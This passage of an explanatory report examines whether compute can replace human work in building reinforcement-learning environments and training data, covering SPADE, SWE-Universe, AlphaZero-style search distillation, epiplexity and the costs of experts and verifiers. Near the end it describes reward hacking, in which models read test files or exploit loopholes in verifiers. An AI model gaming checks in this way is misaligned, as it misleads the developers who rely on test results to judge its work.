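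This steering uses extra compute. In SPADE's runs on games, the agent trains on each environment for four steps, which takes 64 attempts. Another 16 attempts, made with the hint, serve only to score the designer and make up a fifth of the total.

#### What the experiments showed

In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote and played text-based games. Liu and colleagues then tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning puzzles.

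| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 |
| 400 environments built by people | 53.0 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without designer training or memory | 40.5 |
| SPADE without memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without documents | 53.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

SPADE's lead over the 400 human-built environments is evidence for Exchange, because compute and a collection of documents did better than building environments by hand. The lead was only 1.6 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points with an 8-billion-parameter one, so the result depends on having a capable designer. Most of the improvement also came on reasoning puzzles, while scores in competition mathematics rose by about a point.

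An adapting designer also did better than GPT-5.5, a much stronger model that wrote a fixed set of environments in advance. But the GPT-5.5 version also had no memory of earlier environments, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from training the designer. The version that scored 40.5 has the same problem, because it lost both the memory and the designer's training.

It is also unclear how much hint-based regret contributed. Liu and colleagues tried a different reward, based on how far the agent's success in an environment differed from its recent average, and the score was 55.9. But this reward replaced both regret and the 40–60% band. In the smaller models, measured regret was negative for long stretches because the hints misled the agent, yet the models improved.

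There is clearer evidence that the designer needs variety from outside. Without documents, it produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues limited the designer to two categories of skill instead of six and kept everything else fixed. The score fell to 53.7. Like the ReSyn result, this suggests that variety matters when the amount of training stays the same.

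SPADE also wrote environments with simulated tools and databases. Training on these raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of a newer version of BFCL, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. The gains were largest where the benchmark most resembled the generated environments. People were partly responsible for that resemblance, because the prompt they gave the designer described the same general family of tasks, though it included no tasks from the benchmarks.

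Even the full system used much of its compute poorly. Late in training, only about a third of the environments had a win rate between 20% and 80%. Liu and colleagues note that the designer can't write an environment more complex than its base model can express, so they expect complexity to grow only with larger models and more compute for generation.

### Turning public code into tasks

With public code, programmers have already written the software, and the model only has to make it usable for training. The raw material is pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, such as the fix for the leap-year bug. They often come with an explanation and tests.

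*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale-SWE, a system that divides the work among three agents. An environment builder explores the repository, installs whatever the software needs and keeps making changes until the project's tests run. A test creator reads the fix and writes fail-to-pass tests where the programmers left none. It runs them on the code before and after the fix, and revises any that give the wrong result. A problem writer then writes the bug report. It sees the tests so that it can mention any details they require, but it must not reveal the fix. For the leap-year bug, it could write that the library rejects 29 February, but not which line is wrong.

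Scale-SWE began with 6 million pull requests. A model screened these down to 1 million, and building and testing reduced them to 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories, or one task for every 60 original pull requests. Four doctoral students checked 100 of the tasks at random and found 94 valid. If that rate holds for the full set, about 6,000 tasks are faulty.

Alibaba's Qwen team went further in *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), collecting 33.3 million pull requests from five years of public projects and filtering them to about 1 million candidates. Their building agent succeeded on 75.9% of these. Some additional tasks, from pull requests with no linked bug report, brought the total to 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories in many programming languages. The agent writes a fail-to-pass test script for each task, and a separate check rejects scripts that only search the source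 files for the text of the fix.

Letting the agent test and revise its own scripts raised its success rate from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests. This turns compute directly into more data, but only up to a limit. The agent already succeeds on three-quarters of the candidates, so a perfect one could produce only about a third more tasks from them. To get more than that, the developer would need looser filters, new pull requests from programmers, or invented bugs like those in Self-Play SWE-RL.

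Other developers' reports give smaller numbers or describe only their methods. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiMo-V2-Flash used between 10,000 and 100,000 software tasks but did not disclose the technical details. Wang and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3.2's developers generated thousands of environments for general agents. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes mining pull requests and saving successful installation steps as recipes for later projects. It also warns that an environment can pass simple checks even if the intended tests never ran. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* described a pool that combined the developers' own automatically converted code changes with public collections, including Scale-SWE, and still included tasks from commercial vendors.

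### When a stronger model does the writing

All of these systems start from something that already exists, but the amount varies greatly.

| System | Output | Writer | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 1,000 environments | GPT-5 | 100 website names |
| EnvScaler | 191 environments | GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B | Two task collections |
| ReSyn | 418 environments | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 100 keywords, some added by hand |
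| SPADE | New environments throughout training | The model in training | 15,000 documents for each type of environment |
| Scale-SWE | 100,000 tasks | DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro | Pull requests from 5,200 repositories |
| SWE-Universe | 807,693 tasks | A Qwen model trained to build environments | Pull requests from 52,960 repositories |

Existing tool interfaces are another source. *ASTRA* (2026) uses 19,036 tool descriptions from 1,585 online services to produce example trajectories. For reinforcement learning, it breaks questions into smaller steps and turns the steps that need a tool into executable environments.

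Agent World Model used little direct human input beyond a short list of website names, but it relied on GPT-5, which had learned from human writing and code. GPT-5 was also much stronger than the models that trained on its output, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in ReSyn. These gains pass on capability that somebody has already paid to develop. They show that a weaker model can catch up cheaply, but not that a model can improve by itself. A developer whose model is already the strongest available can't rely on them.

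The choice of model affects the quality of the environments it writes. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, the share of environment programs that ran fell from 87% to 77%, and a model checking for bugs found them in every environment it inspected.

Scale-SWE shows how much of a model's improvement can come from imitating another model. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted 25,000 of the tasks and produced 71,498 successful trajectories. Training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate these raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 22% to 64%. But when Zhao and colleagues used the same method on SWE-Gym, an older collection of 2,400 tasks, the model reached 54.8%. About 33 of the 42 points could therefore be gained by imitating DeepSeek on existing tasks.

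A model that writes an environment passes on less of its own ability than one that writes answers, because the student still has to find its own solutions. The writer can also set problems that it couldn't solve itself. For example, it can write a program that finds the path through a grid with the lowest total weight, even if it would lose track halfway through working out the path itself. In another ReSyn experiment, training on answers that Claude had reasoned out gave a score of 68.8 on Big-Bench Hard, while training with checking programs that Claude had written gave 75.2.

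Some generated tasks are hard even for models about as strong as the one that wrote them. GPT-5.1 completed 36.1% of the tasks in Agent World Model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6%. Broken environments explain some of the failures, but only an estimated 12–14% of the tasks are impossible, too few to explain most of the failures. Training on environments written by GPT-5 may therefore improve a model as strong as GPT-5, although Wang and colleagues trained only much smaller models.

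SPADE comes closest to a model improving by itself, since the designer and the agent are the same model. SWE-Universe also partly escapes the objection, because an efficient builder model prepared tasks for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the company's flagship. Programmers had already fixed the bugs, so the builder only had to get their code and tests to run. The flagship reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, but Chen and colleagues give no score for it without this training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

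## The case from search: training on what search finds, and whether computation creates information

Self-play and generated environments use compute to make new tasks, but compute can also improve the answers to existing ones. With more time or more attempts, a model often finds a better solution than its first one. In search distillation, a developer trains the model on that better solution. If the trained model also searches better than the old one, the developer can repeat the process and keep using compute to produce training data without people having to write it.

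### Expert iteration

The clearest version of this loop comes from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tested it on Hex, in which two players place stones on a grid and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Their system has two parts. The apprentice is a neural network that takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability. Such a rule for choosing moves is called a policy. The expert is a program that searches through possible continuations, using the apprentice as a guide. One round of the loop goes like this:

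1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the system collects positions from these games.
2. From each position, the expert simulates thousands of continuations, starting with the moves that the apprentice rates as most probable.
3. The system records how often the expert tried each move.
4. Training adjusts the apprentice until it gives similar proportions directly, without any search.
5. The new apprentice takes the old one's place as the expert's guide.

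The search produces a better policy than the one that guides it because of how it divides up the simulations. Leaving out some refinements, each simulation that reaches position $s$ continues with the move $a$ that has the highest value of

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}} + w\,\frac{\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, $n(s,a)$ is the number that continued with move $a$, and $r(s,a)$ is the sum of their results. The average result, $r/n$, favours moves that have led to wins. The square root favours moves the search has rarely tried, and the last term favours moves to which the apprentice gives a high probability, $\hat{\pi}$. Anthony and colleagues set $w$ to 100, so a move with a probability of 50% starts with a bonus of 50, which falls to about 0.02 after 2,500 visits. As the bonus shrinks,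 the search depends less on the apprentice's probabilities and more on the results of the simulated games.

The share of visits that each move received becomes the training target:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}$$

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search runs 10,000 simulations, the number used for Hex.

| Move | Apprentice's probability | Visits in the search | Training target | Gap |
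|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2,500 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 7,000 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 500 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The apprentice preferred A, but the simulations went better after B. Training raises or lowers each move's score in proportion to the gap in the last column, so the next apprentice will lean towards B in this position and similar ones.

A simpler target would assign 1 to B, the search's final choice, and 0 to the other moves. That would treat A and C as equally bad, although A looked much more promising in the search. Anthony and colleagues compared networks trained on the two targets, using 100,000 positions. The networks predicted the search's chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, which means it would be expected to win about 57% of games between them.

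Trained on more data and playing without any search, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned to imitate. When the apprentice guided a search of the same size, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. Doubling the unguided search's simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. Storing the results of past searches in a network therefore improved play far more than searching for longer.

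An apprentice that only imitates the expert can gain no more in one round than the expert's lead over it, so the loop stops making progress if search no longer improves on the apprentice's own choices. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places expert iteration in a family of methods that alternate between improving a policy and learning the improved version, and notes that tree search bases each improvement on looking several moves ahead, not just one.

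### AlphaZero: proof that the loop works when the rules are exact

DeepMind independently developed the same idea for AlphaGo Zero, using about 100,000 times as much computation as the Hex experiments. AlphaZero then applied the idea to three games with almost no changes. It started from a network with random parameters, so it played randomly at first (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

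AlphaZero's network gives two outputs for a position: move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a number $v$ that predicts the result of the game. The search runs 800 simulations per move and uses $v$ to judge positions that it hasn't played to the end. When a game finishes, the rules determine the actual result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimizes

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

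The squared term brings the predicted result closer to the actual one. The middle term brings the move probabilities closer to the search's visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the last term discourages large parameters $\theta$. A search guided by false predictions would produce false targets, but in AlphaZero, the actual game results, determined by the rules, keep correcting the predictions.

The chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours, and the finished version won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. During training it also found and frequently played each of the 12 most common human openings, without having seen a human game. Most of the hardware produced data, with 5,000 specialized chips generating games and 64 chips of a newer type training the network.

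This is the strongest evidence for Sufficiency in any field. People wrote down the rules and the learning method once, and computation supplied all the training data. But Silver and colleagues list "perfect knowledge of the game rules" among the inputs. The search needs the rules to work out the position after each move, recognize when a game ends and score it. The rules of chess also cover everything that can happen on the board, so a move that wins in the simulation wins in a real game.

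AlphaZero's skills were also narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. A developer who trains a general agent by search needs its skills to carry over to other work, and AlphaZero provides no evidence that they do.

### Search with language models

The simplest way for a language model to search is to sample many attempts at a task and keep those that the verifier accepts. As with larger groups of rollouts, more attempts make some harder tasks usable. Training on the solutions can then raise the pass rate, so finding solutions takes fewer attempts in the next round. But if the pass rate is one in a million, 500 attempts have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a solution, so there is usually nothing to train on.

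A tree search divides an answer into steps and uses more compute on partial answers that look promising. In software repair, it could try several explanations for the leap-year bug and then write patches only for the most likely ones. It is hard to tell which partial answers are promising, since most verifiers check only finished work.

A model can also search within one long answer by trying an approach, abandoning it and trying another. The extra compute goes into longer reasoning instead of more separate attempts. The developer then trains the model to reach the same conclusion in a much shorter answer.

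All of these methods begin with answers that the model is reasonably likely to produce. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, try to go further by splicing together parts of different attempts and breaking the task into smaller goals that are easier to check. They tested this on multi-step questions that were very hard for their models. Ordinary GRPO training lowered the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 4.0% to 2.1%, while they report that training on the results of their search improved it. Splicing produces unusual answers, but the verifier still has to identify the correct ones, so an unsound verifier would let the search fill the training data with errors.

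Some tasks, such as finding the shortest delivery route through a set of cities, are easy to check and can be made harder indefinitely. A program can confirm that a route visits every city and add up its length, and adding cities makes the problem harder without any new human labels. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, have a model search for good solutions to such problems and then train it on the best one found. They discard steps that break the rules and merge steps that make the same choice in different words. Without merging, a language model could use up much of its search on rewordings, a problem that doesn't arise in board games.

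Astorga and colleagues also show how the demands on a search grow with the size of the problem. If the best answer could be any of $N$ equally likely candidates, then

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le \frac{I + \log 2}{\log N}$$

where $I$ is the information about the best answer that the search has gathered. With 1,024 candidates, a 90% success rate requires at least 8 bits of information. With about a million candidates, it requires at least 17. The model must therefore search for longer or get more information out of each step. Extra compute can pay for a longer search, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the search will find anything useful.

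### Self-Play Search Distillation: from board games to mathematics

AlphaZero's networks transferred only to a limited extent, but a language model might learn something more general from the same kind of search. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues tested this in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (September 2026). They trained a small network by self-play on each of four games: Connect4, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess. They then had each network play both sides, running 50 simulations per position, and saved what the search found.

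A program turned these records into written reasoning. In Connect4, for example, the reasoning might be that a disc in one column completes four in a row, while the best alternative doesn't. To make sure such statements were true, the system replayed each line of play under the game's rules and rejected records it couldn't reproduce. About a fifth of the roughly 15,600 training examples were instead questions about the board, such as whether a move was legal or what position it would lead to.

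Training the language model to copy the written reasoning worked poorly. It raised the mathematics scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, but the share of its moves that were legal in unfamiliar games fell from 65% to 35%. On-policy self-distillation worked better. In this method, the model is given only the rules and the board, and writes its own answer. A frozen copy is also given the search record, and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so the model learns to answer more as it would if it had the search record.

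With this method, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the training examples contained no mathematics problems. Its win rate on 15 games that it hadn't trained on rose from 15% to 45%.

#### A control without search

Molfetta and colleagues also ran the same training with moves from a simple player that follows fixed rules, using short explanations and no search. The table compares the two versions across four starting conditions. In the "thinking" setting, the model reasons at length before it answers.

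| Starting model | Mathematics: before / rule-based player / search | Wins on new games: before / rule-based player / search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 / 33.9 / 36.6 | 15% / 35% / 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 / 51.0 / 51.4 | 45% / 45% / 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 / 74.9 / 75.0 | 53.7% / 55.8% / 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 / 19.3 / 19.2 | 45% / 50% / 50% |

The rule-based player produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics and two-thirds of the gain in wins. Search added the other 2.7 points in mathematics, but that difference is uncertain. When Molfetta and colleagues varied the training settings in a separate set of runs, the mathematics average ranged from 31.5 to 36.6, excluding one run that collapsed. The two versions also used positions from different games, so search may not explain the whole difference.

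Search is a more likely cause of the improvement in play. In all three conditions, Qwen won more of the new games after learning from search than after learning from the rule-based player. Llama did equally well with both.

The gains in mathematics depended heavily on the starting model. They were large for a base model with little further training, small for a stronger model, and absent for Llama and for Qwen with thinking on. Board games contain no algebra, so the improvement must come from something more general. The model may have learned to compare options before choosing. It may also have learned simpler habits, such as ending with a boxed answer, which both the games and the mathematics tests required. The rule-based player's success fits this simpler explanation, because its examples contained no comparison of alternatives.

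More varied rules helped about as much as search did. A second training set used five games and nine altered versions of each, with changes such as a different winning condition. After the same number of training steps, the average mathematics score was 39.2, compared with 36.6 after training on the original four games. As in the ReSyn and SPADE experiments, extra compute helped more when it was used to add variety.

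### The objection from information theory

A route-finding problem already determines its shortest route, just as the rules of chess determine the best move in every position. In one sense, then, search adds nothing to what the developer started with. Information theory makes this objection precise.

Let $W$ be some feature of the world, such as the kinds of faults that users encounter in date-handling software. Let $X$ be the bug reports that a developer has collected, and let $Y$ be synthetic tasks that a model generates from those reports. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. According to the data processing inequality,

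$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

However cleverly the model rewrites, combines or extends the reports, the tasks can't reveal more about users' faults than the reports did.

A related result concerns the length of descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a procedure $f$ to the data can add little more than the length of $f$ itself:

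$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + \text{a constant}$$

The rules of the game and AlphaZero's learning method fit in a short program. If the random choices are fixed, running that program produces the finished network. Measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it, the network contains hardly any information beyond the rules and the method, even though its parameters take up megabytes and it plays better than any person.

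### Epiplexity: information for a learner with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026) accepts the mathematics behind both results but argues that it measures the wrong thing, because it ignores the time it takes to work something out. With unlimited time, anyone could calculate perfect chess play from the rules and would learn nothing new from AlphaZero's network. Real learners have limited time, so a network that stores the results of a long calculation is useful to them.

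To measure what such a learner can extract, Finzi and colleagues consider every program $P$ that can predict the data $X$ within a time limit $T$. They choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other part is the number of bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. A longer program is worthwhile only if its predictions save more bits than it adds. The two parts of the best description give the two measures:

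$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \qquad\qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner can find in the data within the time limit. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. A page of repeated letters has little of either, while a page of random letters has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because it has no pattern to learn. A useful textbook has a lot of epiplexity.

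#### A short seed and a million bits

A pseudorandom generator shows how computation can increase information in this sense. The program stretches a short random seed into a long string that no test with a realistic time limit can distinguish from true randomness. Such generators depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because recovering the primes from the product is much harder.

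Take a seed of 256 bits and a generator that turns it into a million bits. By the classical measure, the output contains only 256 bits of information, because the seed determines everything. An observer with limited time can't recover the seed, though, and has to treat almost every bit as unpredictable. Assuming that secure generators exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the increase in time-bounded entropy is nearly the whole difference in length:

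$$H_{\text{poly}}(\text{output}) - H_{\text{poly}}(\text{seed}) > n - k - n\varepsilon - c$$

Here $k$ is the length of the seed, $n$ is the length of the output, $\varepsilon$ is the tiny advantage that the best feasible test could have, and $c$ is a constant. In the example, computation creates almost a million bits of apparent information, but a model could learn nothing from them. Running the generator for longer would not produce useful training data either, because the epiplexity of the output stays close to a constant.

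#### Computation that leaves something to learn

Other short programs do produce structure. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells in which a fixed rule turns each cell on or off based only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting one.

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
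|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

The three programs are almost the same length and take the same amount of computation to run, yet only rule 54 gave the model much to learn. This counts against treating compute as a measure of data quality, since the same number of FLOP can produce trivial, unlearnable or valuable data, depending on the program.

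AlphaZero resembles rule 54. The rules of chess are short, but their consequences include patterns that a player can recognize and use, such as a weak king or a trapped piece. If a position allows a forced checkmate in five moves, the checkmate follows from the rules, but a player who can't search that far doesn't know it is there. Once AlphaZero has searched many similar positions, its network can immediately give the right first move a high probability, which makes this consequence of the rules available to a player with little time to search.

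Finzi and colleagues prove that data with growing epiplexity exist, but they can guarantee only logarithmic growth, which they describe as very modest compared with what models seem to learn from natural data. The case that computation can create a lot of useful structure therefore rests on experiments and on systems such as AlphaZero.

### More structure is not always relevant structure

Epiplexity's main limit, which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, is that it measures how much structure a model learns regardless of what that structure is about. A high value therefore doesn't guarantee better performance on a particular task.

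One of their own experiments shows that higher epiplexity can help with one task and not another. They trained models on records of chess games, written either with the moves before the final board or with the final board before the moves. A model that sees the board first has to work out how the game could have led there, which is harder and gives the data higher epiplexity. These models were much better than the others at judging which side was ahead in a position, but no better at choosing the best move in chess puzzles.

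In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues examined the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks, which they described as largely untested. They trained small models on five separate kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between the epiplexity of the text and the average score on seven tests. With only five data points, this result is suggestive at best. They also chose training text by its expected epiplexity, which raised the average score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 42.2 to 43.3.

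The experiment most relevant to synthetic data trained a generator to write text from which another model could learn as much structure as possible. No external verifier checked the text, yet training on it improved the other model's scores on a set of language tests. For agents, the lack of a verifier would be a serious weakness. For example, detailed, consistent documentation for software that doesn't exist could have high epiplexity. A model could learn a great deal from it and still fail with real software.

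### Consequences of known rules and facts from outside

Epiplexity doesn't weaken the data processing inequality. If a developer's material carries no information about some fact, so that $I(X;W) = 0$, then nothing made from that material alone can carry any either, whatever the learner or the amount of compute. But extra compute can bring out information that the material already contains and that a learner couldn't otherwise extract in time.

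Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for those divisible by 100 but not by 400. With this rule and the date-handling library's code, a model can work out that 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't, search for dates that the library gets wrong, and write a test for each one. Nobody has to report these faults, because they follow from the rule and the code. But suppose a company's old payroll files record birthdays on 29 February as 1 March. That practice doesn't follow from the calendar or the library, so to learn of it, someone has to look at the files or ask the people who made them.

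Running a program in a sealed container only brings out consequences of what the developer already has, because its code and inputs determine what it does. A request to a live service, however, can return something new, such as a changed price or an undocumented error. The agent is then observing the world, which takes access to the service as well as compute.

Search also can't correct a mistake in a simulation's rules. If a simulated airline allows refunds that the real airline refuses, more search will find better ways to get those refunds, and training will teach the agent to rely on them. AlphaZero avoided this problem because its simulated game had the same rules as the real one. Absolute Zero avoided it by running its puzzles in Python itself.

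For Sufficiency, this means that quality can keep rising with compute as long as the original material has useful consequences that the model hasn't yet learned. The rules of chess had enough such consequences to take a network from random play to superhuman strength. For Exchange, it means that compute can in principle replace an hour a person spends working out what follows from known rules, but not an hour spent finding out a fact that the existing material doesn't contain. Even in the first case, the search may need too much compute to be practical.

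## The case that experts, real systems and verifiers remain separate inputs

People who doubt that the quality of training data comes down to compute argue from cases like the old payroll files. They accept that compute can produce a lot of data, but think that real systems, experts and sound verifiers each contribute something compute can't.

### Facts that only real systems contain

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the most capable agents will learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. Silver was also the first author of the AlphaZero paper, so he knows how far computation alone can go.

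Silver and Sutton argue partly from history. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. One from 1,000 years ago might have explained it in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and seeing what happened. They say an agent that never does this will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge, however well it reasons.

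For software agents, the missing facts are usually more ordinary. In a real bicycle-rental service, staff might use the notes field for something its designers never intended, or a payment company might change its interface overnight. A model that writes a copy of the service can include such behaviour only by chance, unless its prompt or training data describes it. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to quickly make buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

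Companies that run real systems can see how people use them. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis of the market for training data, point out that Google owns widely used office software and can observe hundreds of millions of users. Other developers need partners. Barber and Denain mention that Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI with the shopping company Shopify and the payment company Stripe. Owners can also refuse access, however much compute a developer has. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

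Real systems also run at their own pace. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant that follows a person's sleep and activity over many months and adjusts its advice, and more compute can't shorten that time.

Silver and Sutton's argument rules out less than it may seem to, however. They write that any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data will soon fall behind the agent. That counts against a fixed collection of environments, but not against SPADE, whose designer keeps learning. Their main example of success is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. A proof checker is separate from the model, but it is a program, so a developer with more compute can run it more often. Silver and Sutton even list measurements from a materials simulator among possible rewards. They object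 to learning only from human text and human verdicts. They do not measure how much contact with real systems adds to what a good simulation can teach.

### Good work that no test can recognize

Two patches could each fix the leap-year bug. One corrects the leap-year rule in the single place where the library calculates dates. The other leaves the faulty rule alone and adds a list of years in which 29 February is allowed. Both might pass every test, but a programmer who had to maintain the library would reject the second. A researcher likewise told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the unit tests, but some reflect better engineering decisions than others.

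Many professions have no unit tests. Kourabi and Patel report that finance professionals, doctors and lawyers work as contractors for AI laboratories, where they design tasks, write model solutions, specify what should earn a reward and sometimes grade the results. OpenAI similarly used experts, with an average of 14 years' experience, to build GDPval, a benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations, such as making slides for a client who runs a resort. To score a model, experts compare its work with a human professional's and choose the better one.

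Experts also decide which tasks are worth setting. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowing the field and being good at prompting matter more for this than knowing machine learning. A researcher added that task writers should know how people use the product.

Experts can also find out whether a task is possible. If every rollout fails, the scores don't show whether the task is too hard for the model or has no solution. A founder suggested having a second person solve the task without seeing the answer. SPADE's hints are meant to get the same information from compute, but they often misled the smaller models.

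Barber and Denain's interviewees reported more trouble managing experts and checking their work than finding them. One worried about contractors who hand in the output of a language model, which means the developer pays for human work but gets something produced by compute. Total spending on experts may therefore overstate how much expert judgement goes into the data.

Silver and Sutton's essay supports this part of the case only partly. They argue that expert verdicts limit an agent, because it can't learn a better strategy if the expert fails to see that it is better. They would rather measure results. For example, a person eats a cake and reports whether it was good, instead of an expert judging the recipe in advance. That removes the expert, but someone still has to taste each new recipe. If they are right, the recurring human input is what happens to users, and expert judgement matters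 most where results are slow, expensive or dangerous to observe.

### What a verifier's author has to foresee

Barber and Denain describe a task in which an agent uses a copy of Airbnb to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The verifier compares the agent's answer with the correct listing. Before anyone can write the verifier, someone has to decide whether "cheapest" includes the cleaning fee and what to do about listings that require a longer stay. A traveller would settle these points without much thought, but the verifier needs an explicit rule for each. If it leaves out the cleaning fee, training will teach the agent to recommend listings that cost more than they appear to.

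The author also has to guard against reward hacking, the concern that Barber and Denain's interviewees raised most consistently. A check that works with a weak model can fail with a stronger one that reads the test files. So the author has to look through the successful attempts for cheating, close the loophole and start again. Barber and Denain note that preventing reward hacking remained a priority even though models had come to cheat less over the previous year.

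On this view, more compute can increase the need for human work. A longer training run gives the agent more chances to find a loophole, and a more capable model can exploit loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Models can also help look for loopholes, so the argument is weaker if they can check their own tasks well.

Silver and Sutton suggest a way to reduce the human work. If a user asked an assistant to improve their fitness, for example, a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's satisfaction would be used to correct the network if it rewarded the wrong things. They think a small amount of human data could support a large amount of autonomous learning in this way, though people would have to keep supplying it.

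Many of Barber and Denain's interviewees sell environments and profit if buyers believe that good ones are hard to make. But researchers at laboratories, which buy environments, were just as worried about reward hacking. The interviews date from early 2026, and Barber and Denain expected the industry to look quite different within a year.

### Compute and human work as complements

The best-known economic argument for buying human work comes from Mechanize, a company that makes environments and sells them to AI laboratories. In their August 2025 post, Erdil and colleagues compare the price of a task with the cost of the compute used to train on it:

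$$500{,}000 \text{ tokens} \times 64 \text{ rollouts} \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} = \$480 \text{ per run}$$

If a laboratory uses the task in five runs, it spends \$2,400 on compute. A task that costs only \$100 would then be a false economy if it were bad, because most of the \$2,400 would be wasted.

The figure of 64 rollouts comes from DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, and \$15 is what customers paid for a million tokens of output from xAI's Grok 4 model. The half million tokens were a projection, based on the roughly 100,000 tokens per rollout that Erdil and colleagues were then seeing on demanding tasks and growth of about fivefold a year. At 100,000 tokens, the cost is \$96 per run and \$480 over five runs, in line with their view that laboratories should already be spending around \$500 per task.

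From this they predicted that, over the following year or so, laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They also expected laboratories to rely less over that period on automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors, and more on full-time experts who spend months on individual tasks.

#### Whether the prediction came true

In early 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at \$200 to \$2,000 per task, or 8% to 83% of the projected \$2,400 in compute. Some complex software tasks cost \$20,000, but that was rare. That usual range fits the claim that \$500 was already reasonable better than it fits the forecast of a few thousand dollars. The forecast then had about half a year left, and no typical price from around August 2026 appears to be public, so it is still unconfirmed.

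The prediction about methods looks weaker, at least for some developers. Alibaba's Qwen team automatically built 807,693 tasks, which would have cost about \$1.6 billion at \$2,000 each. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek-V3.2 used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, and they expect the leading laboratories to also automate such work.

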